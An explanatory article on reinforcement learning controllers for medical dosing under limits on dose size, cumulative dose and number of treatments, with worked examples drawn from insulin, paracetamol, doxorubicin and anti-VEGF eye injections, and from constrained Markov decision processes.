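# Safe reinforcement learning for medical dosing when the number of treatments is limited

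## Dosing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for repeated decisions from the rewards and penalties that follow them. In medical dosing, the program is a *controller*, a system that recommends or gives treatment. It decides whether to treat the patient now, how much to give and when to decide again. Often it must also keep within limits on the size of each dose and the number of treatments, since every injection, infusion or radiotherapy session carries burden and risk. Most of the research on limiting the number of treatments dates from 2022 to 2026 and has not gone beyond simulated patients.

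Insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes is an everyday example of the problem. People with this disease make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it themselves. A common regimen combines a short-acting insulin at each meal with a long-acting background insulin. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, nerves and kidneys over years, while too much can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure within hours.

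### How a dose rises and fades

*How pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic principles pave the way for optimal basal insulin* describes pharmacokinetics as what the body does to a drug, meaning how the drug's concentration in the blood rises and falls after a dose. Pharmacodynamics is the drug's effect on the body at that concentration.

Insulin's effect on glucose peaks well after its level in the blood. Humalog (insulin lispro) is a common mealtime insulin, and its US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, reports studies of single 20-unit injections in healthy volunteers. The blood level peaked after a median of 1.0 hour and the glucose-lowering effect after 2.4 hours, with individuals ranging from half an hour to 4.7 hours. The drug's half-life, the time in which the blood level falls by half, is about one hour. By a rough calculation from these figures, the blood level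 is below 40 percent of its peak when the effect is strongest. The effect lags because insulin has to bind to receptors and set off metabolic processes that take time.

Background insulin has a flatter course. Lantus (insulin glargine) gives a fairly constant blood level over 24 hours with no pronounced peak, according to its FDA label. In patients with type 1 diabetes, its effect lasted a median of 24 hours but ranged from 10.8 hours to beyond the 24-hour observation period. For some people, the effect of a single daily injection therefore doesn't last the full day.

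The delay matters because of hypoglycaemia, blood glucose that is too low, which can cause seizures or death. The risk is generally highest when insulin's effect peaks, so the harm from an excessive lunchtime dose tends to come two or three hours after the decision. By then the patient may have injected again.

Insulin pumps handle this by estimating insulin on board, the insulin from earlier doses that is still active. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* gives the example of a patient who took 10 units two hours ago and whose pump is set to a four-hour duration of insulin action. The pump's calculation uses a straight-line decline, so 5 units remain, and the pump subtracts them from the next correction dose. The estimate depends heavily on the duration setting, which can be anything from two to eight hours according to *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate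 for Blood Glucose Control*. On the same straight-line rule, a two-hour setting would leave nothing on board and an eight-hour setting would leave 7.5 units. If the setting is too short, the pump adds new insulin on top of active insulin that it no longer counts, which raises the risk of hypoglycaemia.

### The decision problem

*Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a survey by Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), sets out the standard vocabulary. The *state* is the information the controller uses to decide, such as the current glucose reading, its trend and the time since the last meal. An *action* is one of the options available at that moment, such as giving no insulin, 2 units or 4 units. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens after the action.

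For insulin, a designer might award 1 point for every five minutes in which glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL and deduct 20 points for every five minutes below 70. The share of time spent between 70 and 180 is called *time in range*, a standard measure in diabetes trials. The designer has to choose the size of the deduction, because physiology doesn't determine it. A controller that correctly optimised a reward with a deduction of only 2 would probably let glucose get closer to hypoglycaemia.

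The controller's decision rule, called its *policy*, assigns each state an action or a probability for each action. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A state that contains only a glucose reading does not satisfy this assumption. Two patients may both have a reading of 150 mg/dL, but if one of them injected 10 units of insulin an hour ago, their glucose levels will be very different over the next few hours. The usual remedy is to include active insulin in the state.

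A policy's worth in a given state is its *value*, the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The value of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is the total discounted reward from starting in $s$ and following $\pi$, averaged over the ways the patient might respond. A reward that comes $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The best policy has the highest value in every state.

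The discount factor has clinical consequences when a drug acts slowly. If the controller decides every five minutes, Humalog's peak effect comes about 29 steps after the injection. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty for low blood sugar at that point keeps 75 percent of its weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it keeps about 5 percent, and the controller would learn to almost ignore the low when choosing a dose.

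### One update at a time

Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, keeps a table with a number $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the program corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

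Suppose a simulated patient has a glucose level of 220 mg/dL and no active insulin, and the table's entry for injecting 4 units is 10. The program tries the injection. Five minutes later glucose is still high, so the reward $r$ is 0, but the best option in the new state $s'$ has an entry of 14. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the new estimate for the injection is $0 + 0.99 \times 14 = 13.86$, which is 3.86 above the current entry. The program closes only a fraction $\alpha$ of that gap, called the learning rate, because a single experience may be misleading. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses $\alpha = 0.05$ in an insulin experiment, and at that rate the entry rises from 10 to about 10.19. Over many repetitions, the rewards for an afternoon in range raise the entries for earlier and earlier steps, back to the injection that produced them.

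Yu and colleagues explain that the table version provably reaches the right values if the program visits every state-action pair infinitely often and uses a suitable learning rate. The program therefore has to explore. In the simplest scheme, it usually takes the action with the best current estimate and occasionally takes a random one. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead, and the method is called a deep Q-network.

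Q-learning in this form picks from a list of doses, whereas actor-critic methods can choose any dose on a continuous scale. They combine a policy, called the *actor*, with a component that estimates values, called the *critic*. In one update, the actor might choose 4.0 units and add a random 0.3 for exploration, so the simulated patient gets 4.3. The program then compares the critic's earlier estimate with the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state. If this sum is higher than the estimate, the program raises the estimate and shifts the policy toward 4.3 units in similar states. If the sum is lower, the program lowers the estimate and shifts the policy away from 4.3. Yu and colleagues add that actor-critic methods make it easier to build in constraints from the field of application, which is useful when those constraints are dose limits.

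### Where the trial and error takes place

Both kinds of learning take many attempts, some of which have to be bad. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Q-learning on the UVA/Padova simulator, an FDA-approved computer model of type 1 diabetes, with six dose levels to choose from. Each learning run took 2,000 episodes. Even if an episode lasted only one day, a single run on a patient would take about five and a half years.

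Training requires exploration that no physician could order, which is a more serious objection than the time it takes. Exploration means giving doses that the current estimates do not favour, including doses that would put a real person in a coma, and nobody can reset a patient to the starting state afterwards. Insulin's delayed effect adds to the danger, because a mistake shows only once the drug is in the body.

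Researchers therefore train controllers in one of two other ways. The first is to use a simulator with *virtual patients*, which are mathematical models of how one patient responds to treatment. The program can try any dose in the simulator, but errors in the equations lead to errors in the policy. The second is *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from stored treatment records without trying new doses on patients. GLUCOSE, the system in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, learned insulin dosing from the records of 5,228 patients. However, such records contain results only for the doses clinicians chose.

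### What reinforcement learning would replace

The simplest existing method is a fixed protocol. For background insulin in type 2 diabetes, the Egyptian expert panel behind *From guidelines to practice* advises raising the dose by 2–4 units, or 10–15 percent, once or twice a week until fasting glucose reaches 80–130 mg/dL. For mealtime insulin the protocol is a formula. *AIDCare*, a proof of concept for a diabetes app, uses this one:

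$$D = \min\left(D_{\max},\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{\text{ICR}} + \frac{G - G_{\text{target}}}{\text{ISF}} - \text{IOB}\right)\right)$$

ICR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, ISF is the drop in glucose that one unit brings, $G$ is the current glucose level, IOB is insulin on board and $D_{\max}$ is a cap on the dose. At 10 g per unit, a lunch with 60 g of carbohydrate requires 6 units. A glucose reading of 200 mg/dL against a target of 110 adds 2 units, at 45 mg/dL per unit. With the 5 units on board from the earlier example, the formula gives 3 units. The tubeless pump subtracts insulin on board only from the correction, which would drop to zero, so the patient would get the full 6 units for the meal. Both rules are easy to check by hand, but the pump's dose is twice the formula's.

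Clinicians titrate by adjusting the numbers in such formulas. At visits, a diabetologist reviews the patient's glucose record and changes the background rates, carbohydrate ratios and correction factors. *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* predicts that this work will become less common as automated pumps take over. A clinician can consider things that no sensor records, such as a new job or a fear of lows at night, but cannot adjust the settings every five minutes.

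Commercial automated pumps infuse rapid-acting insulin continuously, in place of the long-acting injection. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) describes how these pumps commonly adjust delivery every five minutes using a glucose sensor. Most predict glucose 30–60 minutes ahead. Control-IQ, Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX use *model predictive control*, which forecasts glucose with a mathematical model and sets insulin accordingly. The MiniMed 780G uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which responds to how far glucose is from the target, how that difference has accumulated over time and how fast it is changing. The MD-Logic system uses fuzzy logic, which *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* describes as imitating diabetes clinicians' decisions. Nearly all these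 pumps still require the patient to enter the carbohydrate in each meal. Insulin absorbs slowly from under the skin, as *Closed-loop systems* explains, so a pump that waited for glucose to rise would deliver insulin too late.

Model predictive control and reinforcement learning both plan ahead, but they differ in when they compute what to do. A predictive controller uses a model of the patient to compute a new plan at each step, whereas a reinforcement-learning controller does most of its computation beforehand and stores the result as a policy. Its training can also account for consequences much more than an hour away. Yu and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning needs no accurate model of the body. This advantage is much smaller when training takes place in a simulator, which is itself such a model.

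Tordesillas and Arbelaiz (2019), in *Personalized Cancer Chemotherapy Schedule*, compared two reinforcement learning methods, a deep Q-network and an actor-critic method, with optimal control, which computes the best schedule directly from a model's equations. They simulated a tumour with four equations, for normal cells, tumour cells, immune cells and drug concentration. When the equations described the patient exactly, all three methods cleared the tumour in about 15 days, and optimal control did slightly better. When they made the tumour's behaviour uncertain, the learned policies did better. But optimal control of this kind usually yields a schedule fixed in advance, as the paper notes, while the learned policies responded to the patient's current state. Part of the gain may simply come from feedback, which insulin pumps already use. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin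 Delivery* is similarly restrained about machine learning in pumps, concluding that in the near term it may make proven control methods more efficient without replacing them.

The number of treatments hardly matters with an insulin pump, which can change its delivery 288 times a day with little burden on the wearer. A person on injections can dose perhaps four times a day, and a chemotherapy patient may wait weeks between cycles. Choosing when to treat matters more when there are fewer treatments, and a forecast of the next hour helps little with that choice.

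### A short history

Early work on cancer dosing used Q-learning to schedule chemotherapy in a mathematical model of a tumour, and Tordesillas and Arbelaiz applied neural networks to the same equations in 2019. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues introduced the "AI Clinician", which learned from the records of past intensive-care patients how much intravenous fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It chose doses every four hours, and they evaluated it on records, without treating anyone. More recent systems also learn when to act. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists one that sets both the dose of infliximab and the interval between infusions for children with Crohn's disease, but cautions that many methods in this area still need rigorous clinical validation. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time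 RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (June 2026) presents a controller for sepsis that learns both the treatment and when clinicians should reassess the patient. It did better than equally spaced assessments, but the differences in SOFA score, a measure of organ failure on which higher is worse, were modest, and the paper leaves open whether patients would notice them.

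## Deciding what to limit: dose size, total dose, number and spacing of treatments

Before training starts, someone has to decide which limits the controller must obey and why. There are five kinds of dosing limit: the size of one dose, how fast the dose may change, the cumulative dose, the number of treatments and the minimum interval between them. Some are *hard limits*, which the controller must never break for any patient. Others spare patients discomfort or save staff time, and a clinic may accept a controller that meets them only on average.

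### What each limit prevents

Four of the five apply to paracetamol, a painkiller called acetaminophen in the US. Zentiva's *Paracetamol 500mg Tablets (P)* (2025), the product information for a UK brand, allows adults two tablets (1 g) at a time, at least four hours apart, and up to four such doses (4 g) in any 24 hours. The body turns part of each dose into a by-product that is toxic to the liver. Harvard Health's *Acetaminophen safety* explains that this by-product can build up if someone takes too much, either at once or over several days.

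Limiting only dose size and spacing would not keep everyone safe. Someone who took two tablets every four hours would take six doses, or 6 g, in a day. Zentiva warns that 10 g may damage the liver in adults generally, and that 5 g may do so in people with risk factors such as heavy drinking or starvation. The four-dose limit keeps the total to 4 g, below both figures.

Some harm builds up over months or years. Doxorubicin, an anthracycline chemotherapy drug, can damage the heart muscle, sometimes irreversibly. Pfizer's *doxorubicin hydrochloride* label gives the probability of this damage as 1–2 percent after a total of 300 mg per square metre of body surface (mg/m²), 3–5 percent after 400 and 6–20 percent after 500. The usual dose on its own is 60–75 mg/m² every 21 days, according to NDCList's *Doxorubicin Hydrochloride Injection, Solution*, a copy of the US label. Even at 60 mg/m², the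 bottom of that range, a patient reaches a total of 300 after five cycles and 540 after nine.

The 21 days between cycles protect the patient from infection. Neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, reach their lowest level 10 to 14 days after a dose and usually recover by day 21. An earlier dose would lower their level again before they had recovered.

Limiting how fast a dose can change gives each new dose time to show its full effect. Awiqli (insulin icodec) is a background insulin injected once a week. According to the FDA's *Full Prescribing Information*, it takes three to four weeks to reach a steady level in the blood unless the first dose is larger. A controller that raised the dose every week until glucose looked right would probably raise it too far. Campbell (2026), in *Weekly Insulin Efsitora Alfa (Onswik) Gains FDA approval for Type 2 Diabetes*, describes a slower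 schedule for a second weekly insulin. Patients in one trial started on 100 units a week and moved up to 150, 250 and 400 as needed, one step every four weeks. Fast changes may also do harm directly, since the FDA links rapid improvement in glucose control to temporary vision problems, worsening diabetic eye disease and painful nerve damage.

### Eye injections and the number of treatments

Limits on the number of treatments matter most when every treatment carries a risk, whatever the dose. In neovascular age-related macular degeneration, abnormal blood vessels grow beneath the retina and can destroy central vision. The standard treatment is to inject the eye with a drug that blocks VEGF, a protein that promotes the growth of these vessels. Each injection can introduce bacteria and cause endophthalmitis, an infection inside the eye that may lead to permanent loss of sight.

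Zabaneh, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative incidence of endophthalmitis after intravitreal dexamethasone implant versus anti-VEGF injections*, counted 106 cases of endophthalmitis, an infection inside the eye, after 318,618 anti-VEGF injections, about one in 3,000. If every injection carries the same risk, a patient who has eight a year faces a yearly risk of about one in 375. Zeghlache, Brahim and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment*, point out that each injection also requires a clinic visit and a retinal scan, and they put the average in routine care at five to seven injections a year.

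Doctors use three main schedules. On a fixed schedule, the patient gets an injection at set intervals, typically every month. On an as-needed schedule, the patient still comes every month but gets an injection only if the disease is active. Under treat-and-extend, the patient gets an injection at every visit, and the doctor adjusts the time to the next one. *Treatment regimens for optimising outcomes in patients with neovascular age-related macular degeneration* (Teo, Eldem and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional rule, in which the doctor lengthens the interval by two weeks if the eye is quiet, up to a maximum of 12 weeks, and shortens it by two weeks if the disease is active. For example, a patient on a 10-week interval with a quiet eye would next come after 12 weeks. If the scan then showed fluid, the following interval would be 10 weeks again.

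Matonti, Korobelnik and colleagues (2022) pooled 47 trial reports in *Comparative Effectiveness of Intravitreal Anti-Vascular Endothelial Growth Factor Therapies*. They measured vision in letters gained on a standard eye chart.

| Schedule | Injections, year 1 | Letters gained, year 1 | Injections over two years | Letters gained at two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 10.6 | 8.8 | 22.9 | 7.9 |
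| As-needed | 7.3 | 6.4 | 13.3 | 6.3 |
| Treat-and-extend | 8.2 | 7.6 | 14.6 | 6.4 |

Monthly treatment was clearly better for vision than as-needed treatment in the first year, but its advantage over treat-and-extend could have been due to chance. Matonti and colleagues compared groups from different trials, so differences between patients may explain some of the results. However, Teo and colleagues cite three trials that compared treat-and-extend directly with monthly injections, and none found a significant difference in vision.

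Treat-and-extend requires 2.4 fewer injections in the first year than monthly treatment. At one infection per 3,000 injections, this prevents about one infection per 1,250 patients in that year. All of those patients have fewer visits, less discomfort and less time in the clinic, so reducing this burden is a much stronger reason to limit injections than preventing infection.

### Which limits are hard

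According to a paracetamol label from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, the dose must "under no circumstances" exceed 4 g in 24 hours, but most other limits are less strict.

| Treatment | Limit or usual schedule | Reason | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol, adults | 4 g and four doses in any 24 hours; at least 4 hours apart | Liver damage | Hard limit | MHRA; Zentiva |
| Doxorubicin, total | Heart risk of 6–20% at 500 mg/m²; label warns of increased risk above 550 | Heart damage | Safety limit; clinicians choose a cut-off on a rising curve, then treat it as hard | Pfizer; NDCList |
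| Doxorubicin, spacing | 21 days when used alone | Recovery of white blood cells | Safety limit; longer if blood counts stay low | Pfizer; NDCList |
| Awiqli | One dose a week | Long-lasting low glucose | Hard limit | FDA |
| Aflibercept 8 mg for macular degeneration | Three doses 4 weeks apart, then one every 8–16 weeks | Clinic visits; small infection risk | Mainly burden; monthly doses may resume | FDA; Zabaneh and colleagues |
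| Daily background insulin plus mealtime insulin | Four injections a day with three meals | Discomfort and effort | Burden; the count has no safety ceiling of its own | FDA |

The right limit can also depend on the patient. emc, a UK library of product information, includes a paracetamol product whose dose falls to 500 mg every six hours (2 g a day) in patients with reduced kidney function, and to 500 mg every eight hours (1.5 g a day) if their kidneys have almost failed. A controller therefore has to store limits for each patient, since a single limit per drug would be unsafe.

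In radiotherapy, the number of sessions affects both safety and burden. Clinicians usually divide the total radiation dose into many sessions so that healthy tissue can repair itself in between. Fewer sessions would save travel and machine time, but each would have to deliver more radiation to achieve a similar effect. Cost may also be a reason to space treatments further apart. Gong and colleagues cite work on the cancer antibody atezolizumab in which longer intervals maintained drug exposure and lowered cost.

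### Why a cap on each dose is not enough

Suppose a controller may give at most 5 units of insulin per dose, and the clinician wants no more than 8 units acting at once. Suppose also that 70 percent of a dose's effect is left after an hour. The part of earlier doses that is still acting is called the *residual effect*. With hourly doses, the total evolves as follows:

$$A_k = 0.7\,A_{k-1} + d_k$$

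Here $d_k$ is the size of dose number $k$, and $A_k$ is the amount of insulin acting just after it. Three hourly doses of 4 units give:

$$A_1 = 4, \qquad A_2 = 0.7 \times 4 + 4 = 6.8, \qquad A_3 = 0.7 \times 6.8 + 4 = 8.76$$

The third dose takes the total above 8, although no dose exceeded 5. If the patient kept taking 4 units an hour, the total would climb toward $4/0.3$, or about 13.3 units. The third dose could be at most 3.24 units without exceeding the total cap. The controller could repeat a dose of at most 2.4 units every hour indefinitely.

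A minimum interval helps only with some doses. After two hours, 49 percent of the effect is left, so repeated doses of 4 units never take the total above 7.84. Doses of 5 units, which the per-dose cap allows, reach 8.65 at the third injection. Capping $A_k$ deals with both cases, but it requires an estimate of how quickly the drug fades. That estimate can be very uncertain, as the duration settings on insulin pumps show.

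A limit on the number of doses doesn't require an estimate of how quickly insulin fades, because two doses of at most 5 units can never add up to more than 10 units. On its own, though, a count limit favors fewer, larger doses, so it has to be combined with a cap on dose size.

One example of a narrow cap is the US rule on acetaminophen, which since March 2014 has limited prescription combination products to 325 mg of the drug per tablet. Public Citizen, a consumer group, notes that the rule did not cover non-prescription products containing only acetaminophen. The rule also doesn't limit how many tablets someone takes.

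### Weekly insulin: fewer injections, longer mistakes

The FDA approved Awiqli on March 26, 2026, according to epocrates' *Awiqli approved as the first once-weekly basal insulin for T2DM patients* (2026). It approved Onswik (insulin efsitora alfa) on September 24. Both are weekly insulins for adults with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin and may make too little of it. They reduce background injections from about 365 a year to 52. For people who also inject at three meals a day, total injections fall proportionally less, from 28 a week to 22.

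Awiqli lasts so long because it binds to albumin, a protein in the blood that releases it slowly. Its half-life is about one week, compared with about one hour for Humalog. The stacking arithmetic applies here too, with half of each dose left when the next one is due. Someone who switches from 20 units of daily insulin to 140 units of Awiqli a week builds up to about 280 units just after each injection. The FDA recommends a first dose of 210 units to reach that level sooner. In this simple model, the larger first dose puts the patient exactly one week ahead. This fits the label's figures for reaching a steady level, which are two to three weeks with the larger first dose and three to four weeks without it.

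An accidental extra dose fades just as slowly. By half-life alone, less than 1 percent of an extra dose of Humalog is left after seven hours, while an extra dose of Awiqli takes seven weeks to fall that far. If the patient on 140 units a week injects twice by accident, the amount of insulin in the body stays 50 percent above normal for the whole week. Cutting the next injection to 70 units would then restore the usual level, but until then no dosing decision can remove the extra insulin.

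The FDA reports that patients have needed hospital treatment for severe low glucose after mixing up products, choosing the wrong dose or injecting too often. It also warns that recovery from low glucose may take longer with Awiqli, a once-weekly insulin, than with shorter-acting insulins. Patients should not change the dose for a short illness or a few days of unusual exercise, because the change would outlast the reason for it, so they have to adjust what they eat or their other medicines instead. *Coming Soon! New Once-Weekly Insulin Pen*, a safety notice from June 2026, repeats the warning and adds that Awiqli is seven times as concentrated as the usual long-acting insulins.

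Spacing rules reduce the danger of overlap. A patient who misses an Awiqli injection may take it up to four days late and restarts the weekly count from that day. If more than four days have passed, the patient skips the missed injection. Changing the injection day requires at least four days between injections, according to Patient Care Online (2026). The pen's maximum of 700 units per injection gives little protection because it is ten times the starting dose of 70 units.

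In trials, weekly insulin controlled glucose about as well as daily insulin. Campbell reports that Onswik patients who were new to insulin had 0.50 episodes a year of glucose below 54 mg/dL or severe hypoglycaemia, against 0.88 with daily glargine. In the three other trials, the rates were slightly higher with Onswik, though the differences could have been due to chance. Bellini (2026) notes in *FDA Approves a Second Once-Weekly Basal Insulin* that the approval excludes type 1 diabetes because trials showed more hypoglycaemia. People with type 1 diabetes often need quick adjustments, which a weekly dose makes harder.

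A controller that doses weekly insulin makes about 52 background dosing decisions a year, and the effects of each last for weeks. One trial of Awiqli, a weekly insulin, used an app to adjust the dose. Of the 542 patients who took Awiqli in that trial, 11.8 percent had at least one glucose reading below 54 mg/dL, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

### What counts as a treatment

A *treatment event* is one act of treatment, such as an injection, a chemotherapy cycle or a change in infusion rate. A *clinical interaction* is an occasion when someone assesses the patient and may change the treatment, whether or not a dose follows. A *treatment budget* is the maximum number of events or interactions allowed for one patient over a stated period.

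Whether the limit applies to visits or injections can reverse which schedule looks better. In the first year, as-needed eye treatment takes about 12 visits and 7.3 injections, while treat-and-extend takes about 8.2 of each. A budget of nine injections would fit the average patient on either schedule, but a budget of nine visits would rule out as-needed treatment. Treating both eyes on the same day takes one visit but two injections, each with its own infection risk.

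"One injection" can be ambiguous. A person who needs 1,050 units of Awiqli has to inject 700 and then 350, because the pen can't deliver more than 700 at once. A controller limited to one injection a week would block the second part of a correct dose. Counting an insulin pump's automatic rate changes would use up the allowed number of treatments for no benefit, but counting rate changes makes sense in a ward where a nurse has to make each one by hand.

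Events of the same type can also carry different risks. Zabaneh and colleagues found infection after 0.125 percent of injections of a steroid implant, nearly four times the rate for anti-VEGF drugs, although some of those cases may have been inflammation without infection. *Impact of a structured patient engagement program on treatment adherence, injection persistence* reports three infections among 350 patients, or nearly 1 percent. This figure is not directly comparable with the rate of one in 3,000 injections, because each patient had several injections. A designer who mistook the per-patient figure for the risk of one injection would set the limit far too low.

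The period over which doses are counted also needs to be defined carefully. The paracetamol limit applies to *any* 24 hours, so doses must be counted over a rolling window. A controller whose counter reset at midnight would allow doses at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m., then more at midnight and 4 a.m. The patient would receive six doses, totalling 6 g, within 24 hours, with no more than four on either date.

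A controller that counts only its own doses could exceed the limit on total dose, because doses the patient received elsewhere may already have used it up. More than 600 medicines contain acetaminophen, according to the FDA's *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen*, and the daily maximum of 4,000 mg applies to all of them combined. For doxorubicin, Pfizer requires doctors to include earlier treatment with related drugs in the total, and warns that radiotherapy to the middle of the chest adds to the risk.

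### When a count limit withholds care

The main objection to strict count limits is that some patients need more treatment than the limit allows. In a trial that Teo and colleagues cite, patients with macular degeneration gained 4 letters on the eye chart with quarterly injections and 8 with monthly ones. Teo and colleagues also report that eyes injected more than five weeks apart at the start took much longer to settle and needed twice as many injections over time. If so, a strict limit in the first months could lead to more treatment later.

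Bayer, which sponsors their expert group, sells one of these drugs and so has an interest in frequent treatment. But the *Japanese clinical guidelines for neovascular age-related macular degeneration* also report that vision often deteriorated in patients on long-term as-needed treatment. *Fundamental principles of an anti-VEGF treatment regimen*, which is earlier expert advice, tells doctors to "decide when to treat next, rather than whether to treat now", because small relapses can add up to lasting damage.

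It is also hard to know in advance which patients will need more treatments. In a trial of the higher aflibercept dose, 71 percent of patients with macular degeneration who completed 96 weeks had reached dosing intervals of at least 16 weeks, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves Eylea HD for Extended Dosing*. A treatment limit based on 16-week intervals would have been too low for the other 29 percent. Zeghlache and colleagues ran a competition in which AI systems predicted the next three months of disease from a single visit. The predictions matched what happened only about as often as chance would, even though the best systems were good at spotting changes between two scans.

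A limit on the number of treatments can include a stated exception. According to the FDA label for aflibercept, patients who lose their response on longer intervals may benefit from going back to an injection every four weeks. A controller could have a limit of eight injections a year, with more available if the patient loses at least five letters of visual acuity and fluid returns to the retina. One treat-and-extend trial used that combination as a sign of active disease. The rule should state who approves the extra injections and for how long, and the controller still needs a safe fallback for when the extra injections run out.

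An exception weakens the guarantee, however. "Never more than eight injections" becomes "never more than eight without a doctor's approval", and if doctors approve every request, the limit has no effect. That is reasonable when the limit exists to save visits, but it would be dangerous for paracetamol, where the extra dose itself causes the harm. For doxorubicin, an intermediate case, Pfizer allows treatment to continue past 300 mg/m², but recommends more frequent heart checks and advises doctors to consider dexrazoxane, a drug that reduces heart damage.

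## Writing the limit into the learning problem

A designer can write a limit on treatments into the learning problem in two ways. For an average limit, the designer requires the expected number of treatments to stay below a cap. For a hard limit, the designer includes the number of treatments left in the state and removes any action that would exceed it. The choice affects who receives treatment, even in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

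### One dose and three visits

Suppose a clinician sees a patient three times and can give only one dose in total. At each visit the patient's condition is severe or moderate with equal probability, regardless of what it was before. A dose averts 10 units of harm if the condition is severe and 4 if it is moderate.

*Dynamic programming* solves this by starting at the last visit and working backwards. Let $V_k$ be the harm that the best rule averts on average when $k$ visits are left and the dose is still available. At the last visit there is no reason to save the dose, so the clinician treats either way. At earlier visits the clinician compares the benefit of treating now with the value of keeping the dose:

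$$V_1 = \tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(4) = 7$$

$$V_2 = \tfrac12\max(10,\,7) + \tfrac12\max(4,\,7) = 8.5$$

$$V_3 = \tfrac12\max(10,\,8.5) + \tfrac12\max(4,\,8.5) = 9.25$$

The best rule is to give the dose at the first visit when the patient's state is severe, or at the last visit if it never is. This averts 9.25 units on average, while treating at once averts 7. A direct count gives the same average, since seven patients in eight are severe at least once and benefit by 10 units, and the eighth benefits by 4 units at the last visit.

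Now suppose the clinic only has to keep to one dose per patient on average. Let $x$ be the average number of doses per patient given at severe visits and $y$ the average number given at moderate visits. The clinic wants to maximise $10x + 4y$ with $x + y \le 1$. Patients have 1.5 severe visits on average, so the clinic can give every dose at a severe visit, and the best choice is $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. One way to achieve this is to treat at each severe visit with probability 2/3, which averts 10 units per patient.

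Under that rule, the chance of a dose at any visit is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$, independently of the other visits. The two rules use the same number of doses overall but distribute them very differently:

| Doses received | Average limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 in 27 (30%) | None |
| One | 12 in 27 (44%) | All patients |
| Two | 6 in 27 (22%) | None |
| Three | 1 in 27 (4%) | None |

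Without the hard limit, 7 in 27 patients (26 percent) get more than one dose. The limit prevents this but reduces the benefit by 0.75 units per patient. No rule can keep the full 10 units on average without giving some patients more than one dose, because one patient in eight is never severe and the clinic would have to give that patient's dose to someone who has already had one.

### Limiting the average

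The general form of an average limit is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It attaches a cost to every step and caps the expected total. To limit the number of treatments, the designer sets the cost $c$ to 1 when the controller treats and to 0 otherwise. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le n$$

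where $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected cost and $n$ is the cap.

A cost discount factor $\gamma_c$ below 1 undercounts treatments. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses such a factor, discounting costs at the same rate as rewards. With a factor of 0.9, ten treatments in a row count as about 6.5, and treating at every step forever counts as only 10. To cap the actual number of treatments, the designer has to set $\gamma_c$ to 1 and fix the length of the treatment period.

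When the model is small and fully known, linear programming finds the best policy, and the calculation with $x$ and $y$ was an example of it. Larger problems usually call for a *Lagrangian method*, which turns the cap into a penalty:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - n\right)$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier $\lambda$ as a learned price of breaking the limit. Training alternates between two updates. The program first improves the policy, charging it $\lambda$ for each treatment. It then measures how many treatments the policy uses and adjusts the price, with a step size $\alpha$:

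$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\left(J_C(\pi) - n\right)\right)$$

In the three-visit example, the right price is exactly 10. At any price between 4 and 10 the best policy treats every severe state and uses 1.5 doses per patient. Above 10 it treats nobody. Suppose the price starts at 9.8, the step size is 1 and the program finds the best policy in every round:

| Round | Price $\lambda$ | Doses per patient | Change in price |
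|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

The penalty repeats every three rounds. Doses average exactly one per patient over each cycle, but two of the three policies exceed the limit and the other withholds treatment from everyone. If the program stopped after round 2 or 3, the clinic would get a bad policy. Averaging the policies over a full cycle would give the right one.

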